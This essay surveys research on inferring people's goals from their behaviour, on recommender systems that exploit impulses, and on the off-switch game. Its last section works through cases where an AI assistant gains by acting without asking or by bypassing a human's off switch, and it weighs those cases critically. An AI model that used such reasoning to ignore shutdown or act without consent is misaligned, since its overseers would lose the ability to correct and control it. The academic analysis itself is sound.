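Suppose a woman has nine days to write a paper. Writing is tedious and lowers her utility by 1, while finishing raises it by R, minus a tiny amount for each day she delays. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day if R were comfortably above 1, and otherwise never. A learner that assumes she is rational apart from random slips will therefore treat each idle day as evidence that she doesn't care. For example, it might assign a 20% chance to an idle day if she cares and an 80% chance if she doesn't. Each idle day then multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by four, so six idle days multiply them by 4,096, even if she is a procrastinator who cares a great deal.

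Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, simulated this case with a learner that also had to estimate how randomly the woman acted. After she had been idle for six days, the learner assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. She then wrote the paper on the last possible day, and the learner's estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, because its model could fit the whole sequence only if she acted very randomly. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

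More data reduces errors from small samples, but it doesn't correct this one. The learner can choose only among the explanations its designers gave it, so as evidence accumulates, it settles on the one that fits best, even if none of them is true. Accurate predictions can hide the problem. A learner that expected the woman to be idle was right for eight days running, and an assistant that trusted it on the sixth day might have removed the paper from her calendar.

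### How omissions turn into goals

If a model leaves out something that affects a person's behaviour, the learner has to explain the behaviour another way, often by changing its estimate of the person's goals. The first three cases below come from Steinhardt and Evans, who describe mistakes about what people can do, what they know and what they are planning.

| What the model leaves out | What the learner sees | What it may infer |
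|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know that the café has closed | She walks there and back | She wanted a walk |
| She forgets her passwords | She resets them again and again | Resetting passwords is her goal |
| He wrongly believes that a drug works | He takes it every day | He wants its side effects |
| The bus route on the learner's map no longer exists | He drives to work | He dislikes buses |
| He drives by habit | He sets off towards his office on a Saturday | He likes being near the office |

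The bus case is an error about the person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies errors of this kind, which can be catastrophic.

Even deciding what counts as an action involves an assumption about values. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, the blow may reveal nothing about what he wants. Labelling the blow as a choice, in a program that learns from video, assumes that it reflects what he wants.

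Long-term plans are especially easy to misread. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring tasks to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal could reach 100%, but if it is wrong about how she will pursue the goal on just two days, it scores 98% and looks worse. The records may also stop before the hundredth day. Internet companies have far more short records of many people than long histories of individuals, and even the long histories mostly cover what people do online. Such a history may show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam she was preparing for.

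Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable, but not guaranteed, that a learner that correctly inferred the student's purpose would eventually predict her behaviour better than one that didn't, because it would also predict details of how she studied. They point out that language models built around grammatical structure predicted the next word less well than simpler models that ignored it, even though linguists had good reason to think sentences have that structure.

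### Can a small mistake do great damage?

These omissions are fairly large. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked what happens when the assumed model is almost right. They measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities are correct and grows when people do things to which the model assigns low probability. If a woman orders tea instead of coffee 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.02. If the model predicts 10%, the divergence is 0.75.

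The error in the inferred goals is bounded if some limit on it shrinks towards zero as the model of the person improves, and unbounded if an arbitrarily small error in the model can still make it large. Hong and colleagues proved that it can be unbounded when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any set of observations, they could construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose goals the learner gets badly wrong. The observed actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky sampling.

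Their example is like a heating dial that turns from 0 to 1. A woman likes her room cold and tends to set the dial low, but she greatly overrates a tiny range of settings at the top. The range is so narrow that she rarely picks a setting in it, so a model that omits this quirk describes her almost perfectly. But a learner that sees only one setting, and sees it fall in that range, concludes that she likes her room as hot as possible.

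Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice. They constructed the cases by giving the person a quirk in exactly the settings that appear in the learner's data, as if she knew when the learner would be watching.

### When the error stays bounded

They also proved a more encouraging result. If the person and the model both satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence.

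The average is over the situations the person actually encounters, and c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between possible goals. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

Strong log-concavity means, roughly, that a graph of how well each possible reward explains an action has a single rounded peak. Many ordinary choices seem to fit this. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate becomes more rewarding.

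But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. In a similar case, a woman can walk up the road to two cafés, worth θ and 10 − θ to her, or down the road to a third worth 6. She walks up the road if θ is below 4 or above 6, and down the road if it is in between. If a learner sees her walk up the road, θ could be either low or high, so a slight change in the learner's model could move its estimate from one end of the scale to the other.

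In their experiments, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. In one set, a learner had to infer how much simulated people on small grids valued reaching a goal. Some of these people underestimated their 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence between assumed and actual behaviour, but less than proportionally. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how simulated pilots steered, although some misjudged their engines and others were still learning.

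The researchers then collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers made its assumed model more like this human behaviour.

These results are good evidence for narrow tasks, but in each experiment the designers had supplied all of the reward function except one number, which the learner had to find. The researchers could also build an accurate model of the Lunar Lander players because they knew where the players were trying to land, whereas nobody knows what the doughnut eater wants.

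A bounded error can still be large. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues give an upper bound on the divergence that depends on how far the assumed discount factor is from the true one. With the rewards and actions of their grids, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, which rules out practically nothing, so the experiments are more reassuring than the formula.

### Which mistakes do standard methods tolerate?

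In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which wrong assumptions would still lead a learner to the right goals if it had unlimited data. In their framework, the learner assumes one planner while the person uses another. The learner then finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed planner. The method is robust to the mistake if every reward function the learner could find is equivalent to the true one.

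One of their definitions treats two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all possible policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that this happens exactly when some combination of three changes turns one function into the other:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, as when a shop converts all its prices to another currency.
- Moving reward earlier or later at the person's discount rate, as when a hotel takes a deposit and returns it with just enough interest to make up for the wait.
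- Moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action without changing its average, as when a ticket that always pays 5 is replaced by one that pays 10 half the time.

A method that recovers goals up to these changes tolerates a mistake exactly when the person behaves as the assumed planner would with an equivalent reward function. If a woman chooses with Boltzmann noise and a β of 1, but the learner assumes a β of 10, it will infer rewards a tenth of their true size, which leaves their order unchanged. Boltzmann methods therefore tolerate any error in β, as long as the same β applies to all her choices. Methods that assume people always choose the best option can't recover a full ranking even when the assumption is true, because such choices show only what someone likes best.

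### Small errors about discounting and chance

In this framework, two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so a slight error counts the same as a severe one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart, which roughly means they are unrelated. A small distance limits how badly an agent can do by pursuing one reward function instead of the other.

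By this measure, methods that assume ordinary discounting can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount. For example, Anna and Bea both discount each day by a factor of 0.89. Anna gets 89 units of pleasure from a party and a hangover worth −100 the next day, which counts as −89 when she decides. Bea gets neither pleasure nor a hangover. The party is worth 0 to both of them when they decide, so they go equally often.

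If a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 knew how Anna and Bea felt, it would value Anna's party at 89 − 90 = −1 and Bea's at 0. But it sees only their behaviour, which is identical, so it can't tell them apart. If Anna's pleasure were 89,000 and her hangover −100,000, she would behave in the same way, but the difference between the two values would be 1,000. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a serious mistake if the rewards are large enough.

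The same problem arises if the learner is wrong about probabilities. Suppose a shortcut gets drivers home early half the time and leaves them stuck in traffic half the time. One driver values getting home early at 10 and being stuck at −10. Another would rather sit in the car with an audiobook than go home, so his values are reversed. Both are indifferent to the shortcut. If the learner thinks the shortcut works 60% of the time, it would value the shortcut at 2 for the first driver and −2 for the second, but it cannot tell from their behaviour which driver is which.

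Small errors in the record of someone's behaviour can also matter. If β is 1, a person whose reward for tea is 0.01 higher than for coffee orders tea 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference orders it 49.75% of the time. Misrecording one order in 200 could make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying by itself, since people are unlikely to be so close to indifferent about everything. But they prove that requiring the rewards to be large doesn't solve the problem, because adding 1,000 to every reward doesn't make anyone's preference stronger. However, their distance measure is 1 for any complete reversal, even of a very weak preference, and mistaking a nearly indifferent tea drinker for a coffee drinker does her little harm.

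### Is inference from behaviour fragile?

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of human error will lead to better estimates of what people want, but Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult. Their theorems about discount factors even seem to contradict each other. Hong and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most proportional to the mismatch between the assumed and actual discount factors, while Skalse and Abate prove that any mismatch can cause a large error.

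Both results can be true because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits a person's behaviour. This rules out pairs like Anna and Bea, who behave identically but have different rewards. No such pairs arise if the only unknown is the position of a landing pad. But Skalse and Abate prove that if a learner has to consider every possible reward function, such pairs exist whenever a person's actions make any difference to what happens next.

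Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared distance between reward parameters. Under this measure, doubling every reward can look like a large error, although it changes no decision. Two tiny reward functions can also look almost identical even if they rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist. They also warn that designers who rely on their limit when its conditions fail could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

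Skalse and Abate's own definition is very demanding, because a single contrived pair of reward functions is enough to make a method fail. The pair can include goals that few people have, such as ones where pleasures of 89,000 almost exactly cancel pains of 100,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might get better guarantees by considering only plausible goals, such as simple ones, but designers would then have to make sure they hadn't excluded the person's real goals.

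The smoker is a more realistic test. Suppose a cigarette gives her 1 unit of pleasure now and does harm H in twenty years. If she discounts each year by a factor of 0.80, the harm counts for 0.80²⁰ × H when she decides, so her smoking implies that H is less than about 87. If the factor is 0.79, the limit is about 112, and if it is 0.90, about 8. An error of 0.01 in the factor has a moderate effect, but an error of 0.10 changes her apparent concern for her health about tenfold. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so the larger error is hard to rule out.

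In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that knew which bias a person had made better inferences for some biases than for others, but these differences were far smaller than the harm from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a reward at the bottom of a grid because she couldn't see as far as the one at the top. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the bottom reward was worth nearly as much as the top one, or more.

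A recent result supports a position between the two. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies systems that learn from people's comparisons but can't directly observe everything relevant, such as what a user believes. One part of its limit on the reward error shrinks as people make more comparisons. Another part comes from the system's faulty model of the hidden facts, and more comparisons don't remove it. This second part stays bounded if the effects of past hidden states fade quickly enough. A passing mood might meet that condition more easily than a belief held for years. But the result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes how people choose, so it doesn't cover errors about human weakness.

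Designers may also be able to find and correct their mistakes. Skalse and Abate recommend examining the inferred rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of information. Testing predictions in new situations can also reveal some errors. Suppose the woman who spent 99 days on boring tasks took a shortcut to her goal when she found one. A learner that had inferred she enjoyed the tasks would have wrongly predicted that she would carry on with them.

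This test doesn't catch every error. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse whatever happens. The theory that he values smoking predicts what he would do in a wide range of situations, including some he will never face. People who reject that theory do so because of what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that designers can easily turn such knowledge into formal assumptions.

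## Would the system serve people's impulses instead of their goals?

If a system inferred that Bob smokes because he values smoking, it would help him smoke. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products people see, already act on a similar assumption. They predict what a user will click on, watch or reply to, and show more of it.

Social media companies have a commercial reason to serve people's impulses, since they earn advertising revenue by holding attention, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains. But *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a company could serve its users badly even if it only wanted to make them happy.

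### A host who keeps refilling the bowl

In their example, a party guest finds that she has eaten nearly all the potato chips in front of her. Her host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, though she was hoping he would take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he would probably have been right to refill it.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a social media user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. After each post or video, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, she carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. For each item, she also gives up W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing.

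On average she wants 1/(1 − q) items, and then stays for another p/(1 − p) because her impulsive self keeps going. Therefore

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self knows all this in advance and doesn't open the app if the expected benefit is negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so she wants ten items.

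| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items per visit | Session length | Net benefit of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0, because she stays away | −9 if she went |

If a company made its content steadily more moreish, her sessions would grow from 10 items to nearly 20, and then she would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. In this example, those sessions are 20 items long. If the company had instead made its content interesting enough that she wanted 20 items, with no moreishness, her sessions would have been just as long and her net benefit would have been 20. The company can't tell from session length alone which of these it has done.

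Engagement and welfare can also diverge when no impulse is involved. Someone who wants to mend a tap may sit through ten instructional videos when one good one would do. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that holds people longest isn't the best for them, it is either more moreish or, as with the tap videos, holds their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best thing the company can do for its users. Moreishness isn't always bad either, because a science series that is hard to stop watching may also be more worthwhile.

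Like every model of human error, this one makes a normative assumption. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. It also gives the user two protections that people may lack. First, she correctly predicts how a visit will turn out, whereas the gym members who overpaid for their contracts misjudged how they would behave later. Second, she can stay away. If she couldn't, the user in the last row would have sessions of 29 items and lose 9 each time, while the company's figures would look better than ever. People can delete an app, but they would find it harder to avoid a system that ran their country's health service.

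### What Twitter users said they wanted

The model shows how engagement and welfare could diverge, but not whether they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for evidence on Twitter. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking program was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

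In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. They needed the recent tweets for comparison because a feed could be full of angry posts simply because the user follows angry people.

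Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Users in the audit rated its tweets slightly higher overall than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The ranked feed contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and its tweets left users feeling worse about the other side.

On the whole, users liked the engagement-based feed a little better than the alternative, which counts against the idea that such a feed gives people mostly what they don't want. Engagement and preference diverged modestly, on political tweets. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and rating twenty tweets one after another is not much like scrolling past them. Still, if engagement had been a good guide to what these users wanted from political tweets, they should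 have preferred the engagement-based feed there too.

More recent evidence suggests where the misreading comes from. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. They asked the users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and the preservation of nature, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They measured how well the users' ranking of the values matched the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

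| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts that users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The posts of the accounts people followed also agreed with their values, at 0.30 for the whole sample. So most of what these users did on X, except for replying, was a fair guide to what they cared about. People often reply to posts because they object to them, and code that Twitter published in 2023 shows that its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post she detests may therefore see more posts like it, and argue with those.

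Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally. They recorded likes, reposts and replies for only a day, and could analyse those of just 149 people. In a second study, the figure stayed clearly negative for Democrats but was slightly positive for Republicans. If the explanation is right, the ranking mistakes objections for requests, which is a different problem from weakness of will.

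### Mistaking a weakness and exploiting it

The host who refills the chips because he thinks his guest loves them has made a mistake, and he will take the bowl away if she tells him she wishes she could stop. Another host might know she is trying to stop and refill the bowl anyway because he owns shares in the chip company. If she told him the same thing, he would learn that she finds chips hard to resist and keep refilling the bowl.

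Better information about people's weaknesses will improve the behaviour of a system that aims to serve their goals but mistakes impulses for goals. A system that aims at something else, such as longer sessions, can use the same information to find out which tricks work on which people. It doesn't need a concept of weakness to do this. For example, a program rewarded for completed views can learn that cliffhangers keep a woman watching until two in the morning, even if it never estimates whether she wants to be awake.

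The remedies also differ, because removing the profit motive would not correct an honest mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a volunteer who writes a browser plug-in to re-rank feeds for users' benefit. If the plug-in had only users' past activity to go on, it would have to favour whatever engaged them, just as the company does.

### A simulation of exploitation

To compare the effects of different kinds of knowledge, Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that picks one video a day for a user from 1,000 new ones. Each video has five features that matter to people's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that play on their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching preferences and five matching susceptibilities. If D is the distance between the video and the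 user's preferences, and E is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones she is susceptible to, the probability that she watches to the end is

exp(−D² − E²).

Only the preferences affect how much the video benefits her. Watching it is worth 10 − 100 × D², and what she would have done otherwise is worth 0, so she gains only if D² is below 0.1.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew the users' preferences and irrationalities, and aimed to get its videos watched, succeeded about 77% of the time. Its users' average welfare was about −2.4, so they would have done better without it. A recommender that always chose the video the user would most prefer got about 46% of its videos watched, but its users' welfare averaged about +3.

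Three invented videos show how this happens.

| Video | D² | E² | Chance that she watches it | Benefit if she does | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film she would like best | 0.04 | 0.80 | 43% | 6 | 2.6 |
| A mediocre serial full of cliffhangers | 0.14 | 0.10 | 79% | −4 | −3.1 |
| A good film with a gripping start | 0.05 | 0.30 | 70% | 5 | 3.5 |

A recommender designed to maximise views picks the serial, while one based only on her preferences picks the first film, which she will probably not finish.

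### Is it more dangerous to know people's weaknesses than their values?

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that, however powerful an AI is, it is more dangerous for it to know people's weaknesses than their values. They reason that a system that knows only what people value has to offer them something they value to influence their behaviour, whereas a system that knows only their weaknesses can do so while giving them nothing.

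The gap between −2.4 and +3 is weak support for this, because it comes from the two recommenders' different objectives. A better comparison is between two others that shared the objective of getting views, where one started with information about users' preferences and the other with information about their irrationalities. They got equally many videos watched at first, and the one with information about preferences did less harm. But as both learned from what people watched, they moved towards the behaviour of the recommender with full information, as did one that had started with none. Keeping information about people's weaknesses from a system would therefore protect people only for a while if the system is rewarded for exploiting those weaknesses.

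The model also assumes that certain features are irrational. All ten features work the same way in the formula for watching, and five count as irrationalities only because the formula for welfare leaves them out. Appealing to those five therefore does people no good in the model. But many viewers enjoy a cliffhanger, and for them it contributes to welfare as genre and storyline do. The model could also be wrong in the other direction. Gorman and Armstrong point out that people may suffer from having their weaknesses exploited, which the model counts as neutral.

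The minus sign in −2.4 depends on another assumption. If watching were worth 20 − 100 × D², because the user had little else to do, the serial in the table would be worth +6 to her instead of −4, though still less than either film. The model therefore supports the claim that maximizing views leaves people worse off than better recommendations would. It gives weaker support to the claim that maximizing views leaves them worse off than having no recommender at all.

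The third video raises a more basic difficulty, because it has the highest expected benefit but a recommender can find it only by knowing what will hold her attention as well as what she values. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) develops this idea with a model in which people choose by a weighted mixture of an option's lasting value and its temptation. The options include everything they could do away from the platform. Suppose a man gives value a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75, and will gamble online unless something appeals to him more.

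| Option | Value | Temptation | Appeal when he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Cat video | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |

A recommender that considers only value offers him the lecture, so he gambles and gets a value of 0. One designed to maximise clicks offers the cat video, and he gets 1. One designed to maximise the value he gets, accounting for what tempts him, offers the science show, and he gets 6. For a student who ought to be revising, this last recommender might choose something dull so that she goes back to her books.

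In simulations with 1,000 users, Anwar and colleagues found that a recommender of this third kind beat one that knew only the value of each item. It also did best in a test based on real film ratings, though they had to simulate the clicks and assume that temptation never affects a rating. These results depend on their model of temptation being right, but they still show that knowing people's weaknesses doesn't make every system more dangerous, because a system that aims at people's welfare can use the knowledge to help them.

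Gorman and Armstrong recommend that an AI learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. That would be safer for a system whose aims are still unfinished or wrong, which is the case that worries them. But Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved that a system can't infer values from behaviour without some assumption about how people err. Designers who don't want the system to mistake a smoker's habit for her goal therefore have to give it some account of her weakness. If they have also given it the wrong aim, it could use that account to sell her cigarettes.

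### In defence of what people choose

A defender of revealed preferences would object to calling this behaviour weakness. A nurse who watches cat videos after a twelve-hour shift may want exactly that, and it would be presumptuous to treat it as a lapse and send her lectures. Even if poor self-control explains nearly a third of social media use, as the smartphone experiment suggested, someone has to decide which third. If the user doesn't, a company or a machine will overrule her for her own good.

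People's stated wants can be for show, or just wishful. Milli and colleagues note that economists have tended to trust choices more, because stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour and may reflect what people think researchers want to hear. Netflix first learned from customers' DVD ratings, but Gorman and Armstrong report that it found engagement, and later whether people kept subscribing, more useful for its business. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one author chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Perhaps the wish to see it had been sincere all along, or perhaps there was just little else to do on the plane.

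Personalised recommendations can also do people a lot of good. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalised rankings with a list of bestsellers. They estimated that personalisation benefited consumers substantially, though some much more than others. But economists usually estimate such benefits from people's choices, so this evidence is weaker for purchases that people later regret.

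Overriding what people engage with can also make their experience worse. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative feed rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The sample was 9,386 Americans, including a control group. Some rankings promoted constructive posts, for example, and others added reliable news. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations, but users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.04 standard deviations. Most of the decline in experience came from two rankings, one that inserted news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The rankings served the researchers' idea of a healthier society rather than the users' own goals, so the experiment tested paternalism more than it tested serving people's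 considered wishes.

The experiment also weakens the assumption that existing feeds at least show people what holds their attention. Under the new rankings, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds more per day on X. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and people scroll more on their phones.

Serving people's considered wishes also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets in each user's feed by what that user had asked for, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because the re-ranking dropped tweets from the other side and insults aimed at the user's own side. Insults aimed at opponents remained about as common. People may want such a feed on reflection, but it may still be bad for them or their country.

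The defence is right that a system shouldn't ignore what people do in favour of what they say. It is less convincing as a case for following every click, because people also reveal their preferences when they choose which accounts to follow, which posts to pass on to friends and whether to switch on a reminder to take a break. A woman who sets her phone to interrupt her after half an hour, and then scrolls past the reminder, has made two choices. A company that learns only from the scrolling does not respect her choices more than one that learns from both.

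## Would it stop deferring to people?

A system that saw enough people ignore their own reminders might stop trusting human behaviour as a guide to people's interests. An order to switch the system off is also human behaviour, so the system might treat it as weak evidence that it should stop.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* reduces this worry to a small calculation. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

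Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 7. Whatever the robot believes, waiting for such a person is never worse than the other options, because she stops only what would have harmed her. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

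Now suppose she decides wrongly at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

This falls below 4 when e exceeds 0.3, and the robot then does better by acting without her. That threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts at once. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should wait as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Evidence that people make mistakes therefore justifies ignoring them only if it shows that they make more mistakes than the machine about the decision in question.

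| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is confident about what it should do will defer only to people who rarely make mistakes. This is sometimes right, as with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the child an off switch, since it knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

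But a robot can also be confident when it shouldn't be. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that is 90% sure its owner would like an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better not to ask. Even a sensible owner's answer could mislead it, because the assistant might mishear her or she might be deceiving herself about what she wants. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would lose nothing by listening to her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth concludes that a machine can value information from people without deferring to them, and that whether it defers depends on the beliefs it starts with.

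### Does weakness over cake matter?

Suppose the smoker breaks her resolution on nine evenings out of ten, and a machine concludes that she gets 90% of her decisions wrong. If it applied that figure to her decision to switch it off, her order to stop would make it *more* confident in its plan.

| Assumed error rate | Chance that the action is good after she says "stop" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 50% |
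| 90% | 95% |

The last row is absurd because e is supposed to measure her errors about this particular action, and her smoking is weak evidence of those. She gives in to cigarettes because they are close and she craves them, but she has no similar craving to switch off a machine that is rerouting the city's water supply. If she tells it to stop, she probably has a reason, though the reason may be a bad one.

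A formula in *The Off-Switch Game* makes the same point more generally. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

incentive to wait = σ² × r − |μ| × c.

Here r is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value to her, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she pressed the switch at random, r would be zero and the robot would have no reason to wait. Akrasia reduces r only if it makes her decisions *about the switch* less sensitive to the action's value to her.

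The paper models human error as Boltzmann noise, which makes serious mistakes rare. A person who decided wrongly 27% of the time when 10 units were at stake would decide wrongly only about once in 20,000 times when 100 units were at stake. On that model, a machine could see someone make bad choices about lunch every day and still trust her decision about shutdown. The model probably underestimates how often people make serious mistakes, since important decisions are often hard.

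The direction of the error matters too. Suppose she wrongly stops good actions at a rate e₁ and wrongly allows bad ones at a rate e₂. In the original example, waiting is worth 7 − 7e₁ − 3e₂, so if e₁ is zero, it can't be worth less than 4. Someone who never stops a good action gives the robot no reason to bypass her, because at worst she lets it do what it would have done anyway. Much everyday weakness is a failure to stop something, as when people can't put their phones down, so it doesn't give the robot a reason to bypass them either.

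Weakness of will does matter to shutdown when the machine is keeping someone from a temptation. Suppose the smoker asks an assistant on Sunday to lock up her cigarettes and not to give in to her, and on Monday evening she orders it to open the drawer. Both orders are hers, and there is a good case for following Sunday's. If she then reaches for the off switch, craving may well be the reason. But if the machine lets her switch it off, the worst that can happen is that she breaks her resolution, while a machine that refused could also refuse when it had misunderstood her Sunday request.

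A machine is harder to defend if it locks up the smoker's cigarettes without being asked, or cancels the flyer's tickets because it predicts he will regret the trip. It would need to know that he is acting against his own judgement, and he may just be visiting his mother. He probably knows more about his reasons than the machine does, so he could be less likely to be wrong about this decision even if his self-control is terrible.

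People's ignorance is a more serious problem than their weakness if the machine knows things they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with some code for deleting files. The owner knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. Each possibility is equally likely.

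| Owner's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the owner's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. The owner is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what she wants, but it still does better by sometimes acting without asking her. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. Giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less.

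### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what a person wants and then does what seems best for her. The paper proves that the second robot does at least as well as the first on average if it has an accurate model of her and makes the best use of her orders. Blind obedience is the best policy only if she never gives a wrong order.

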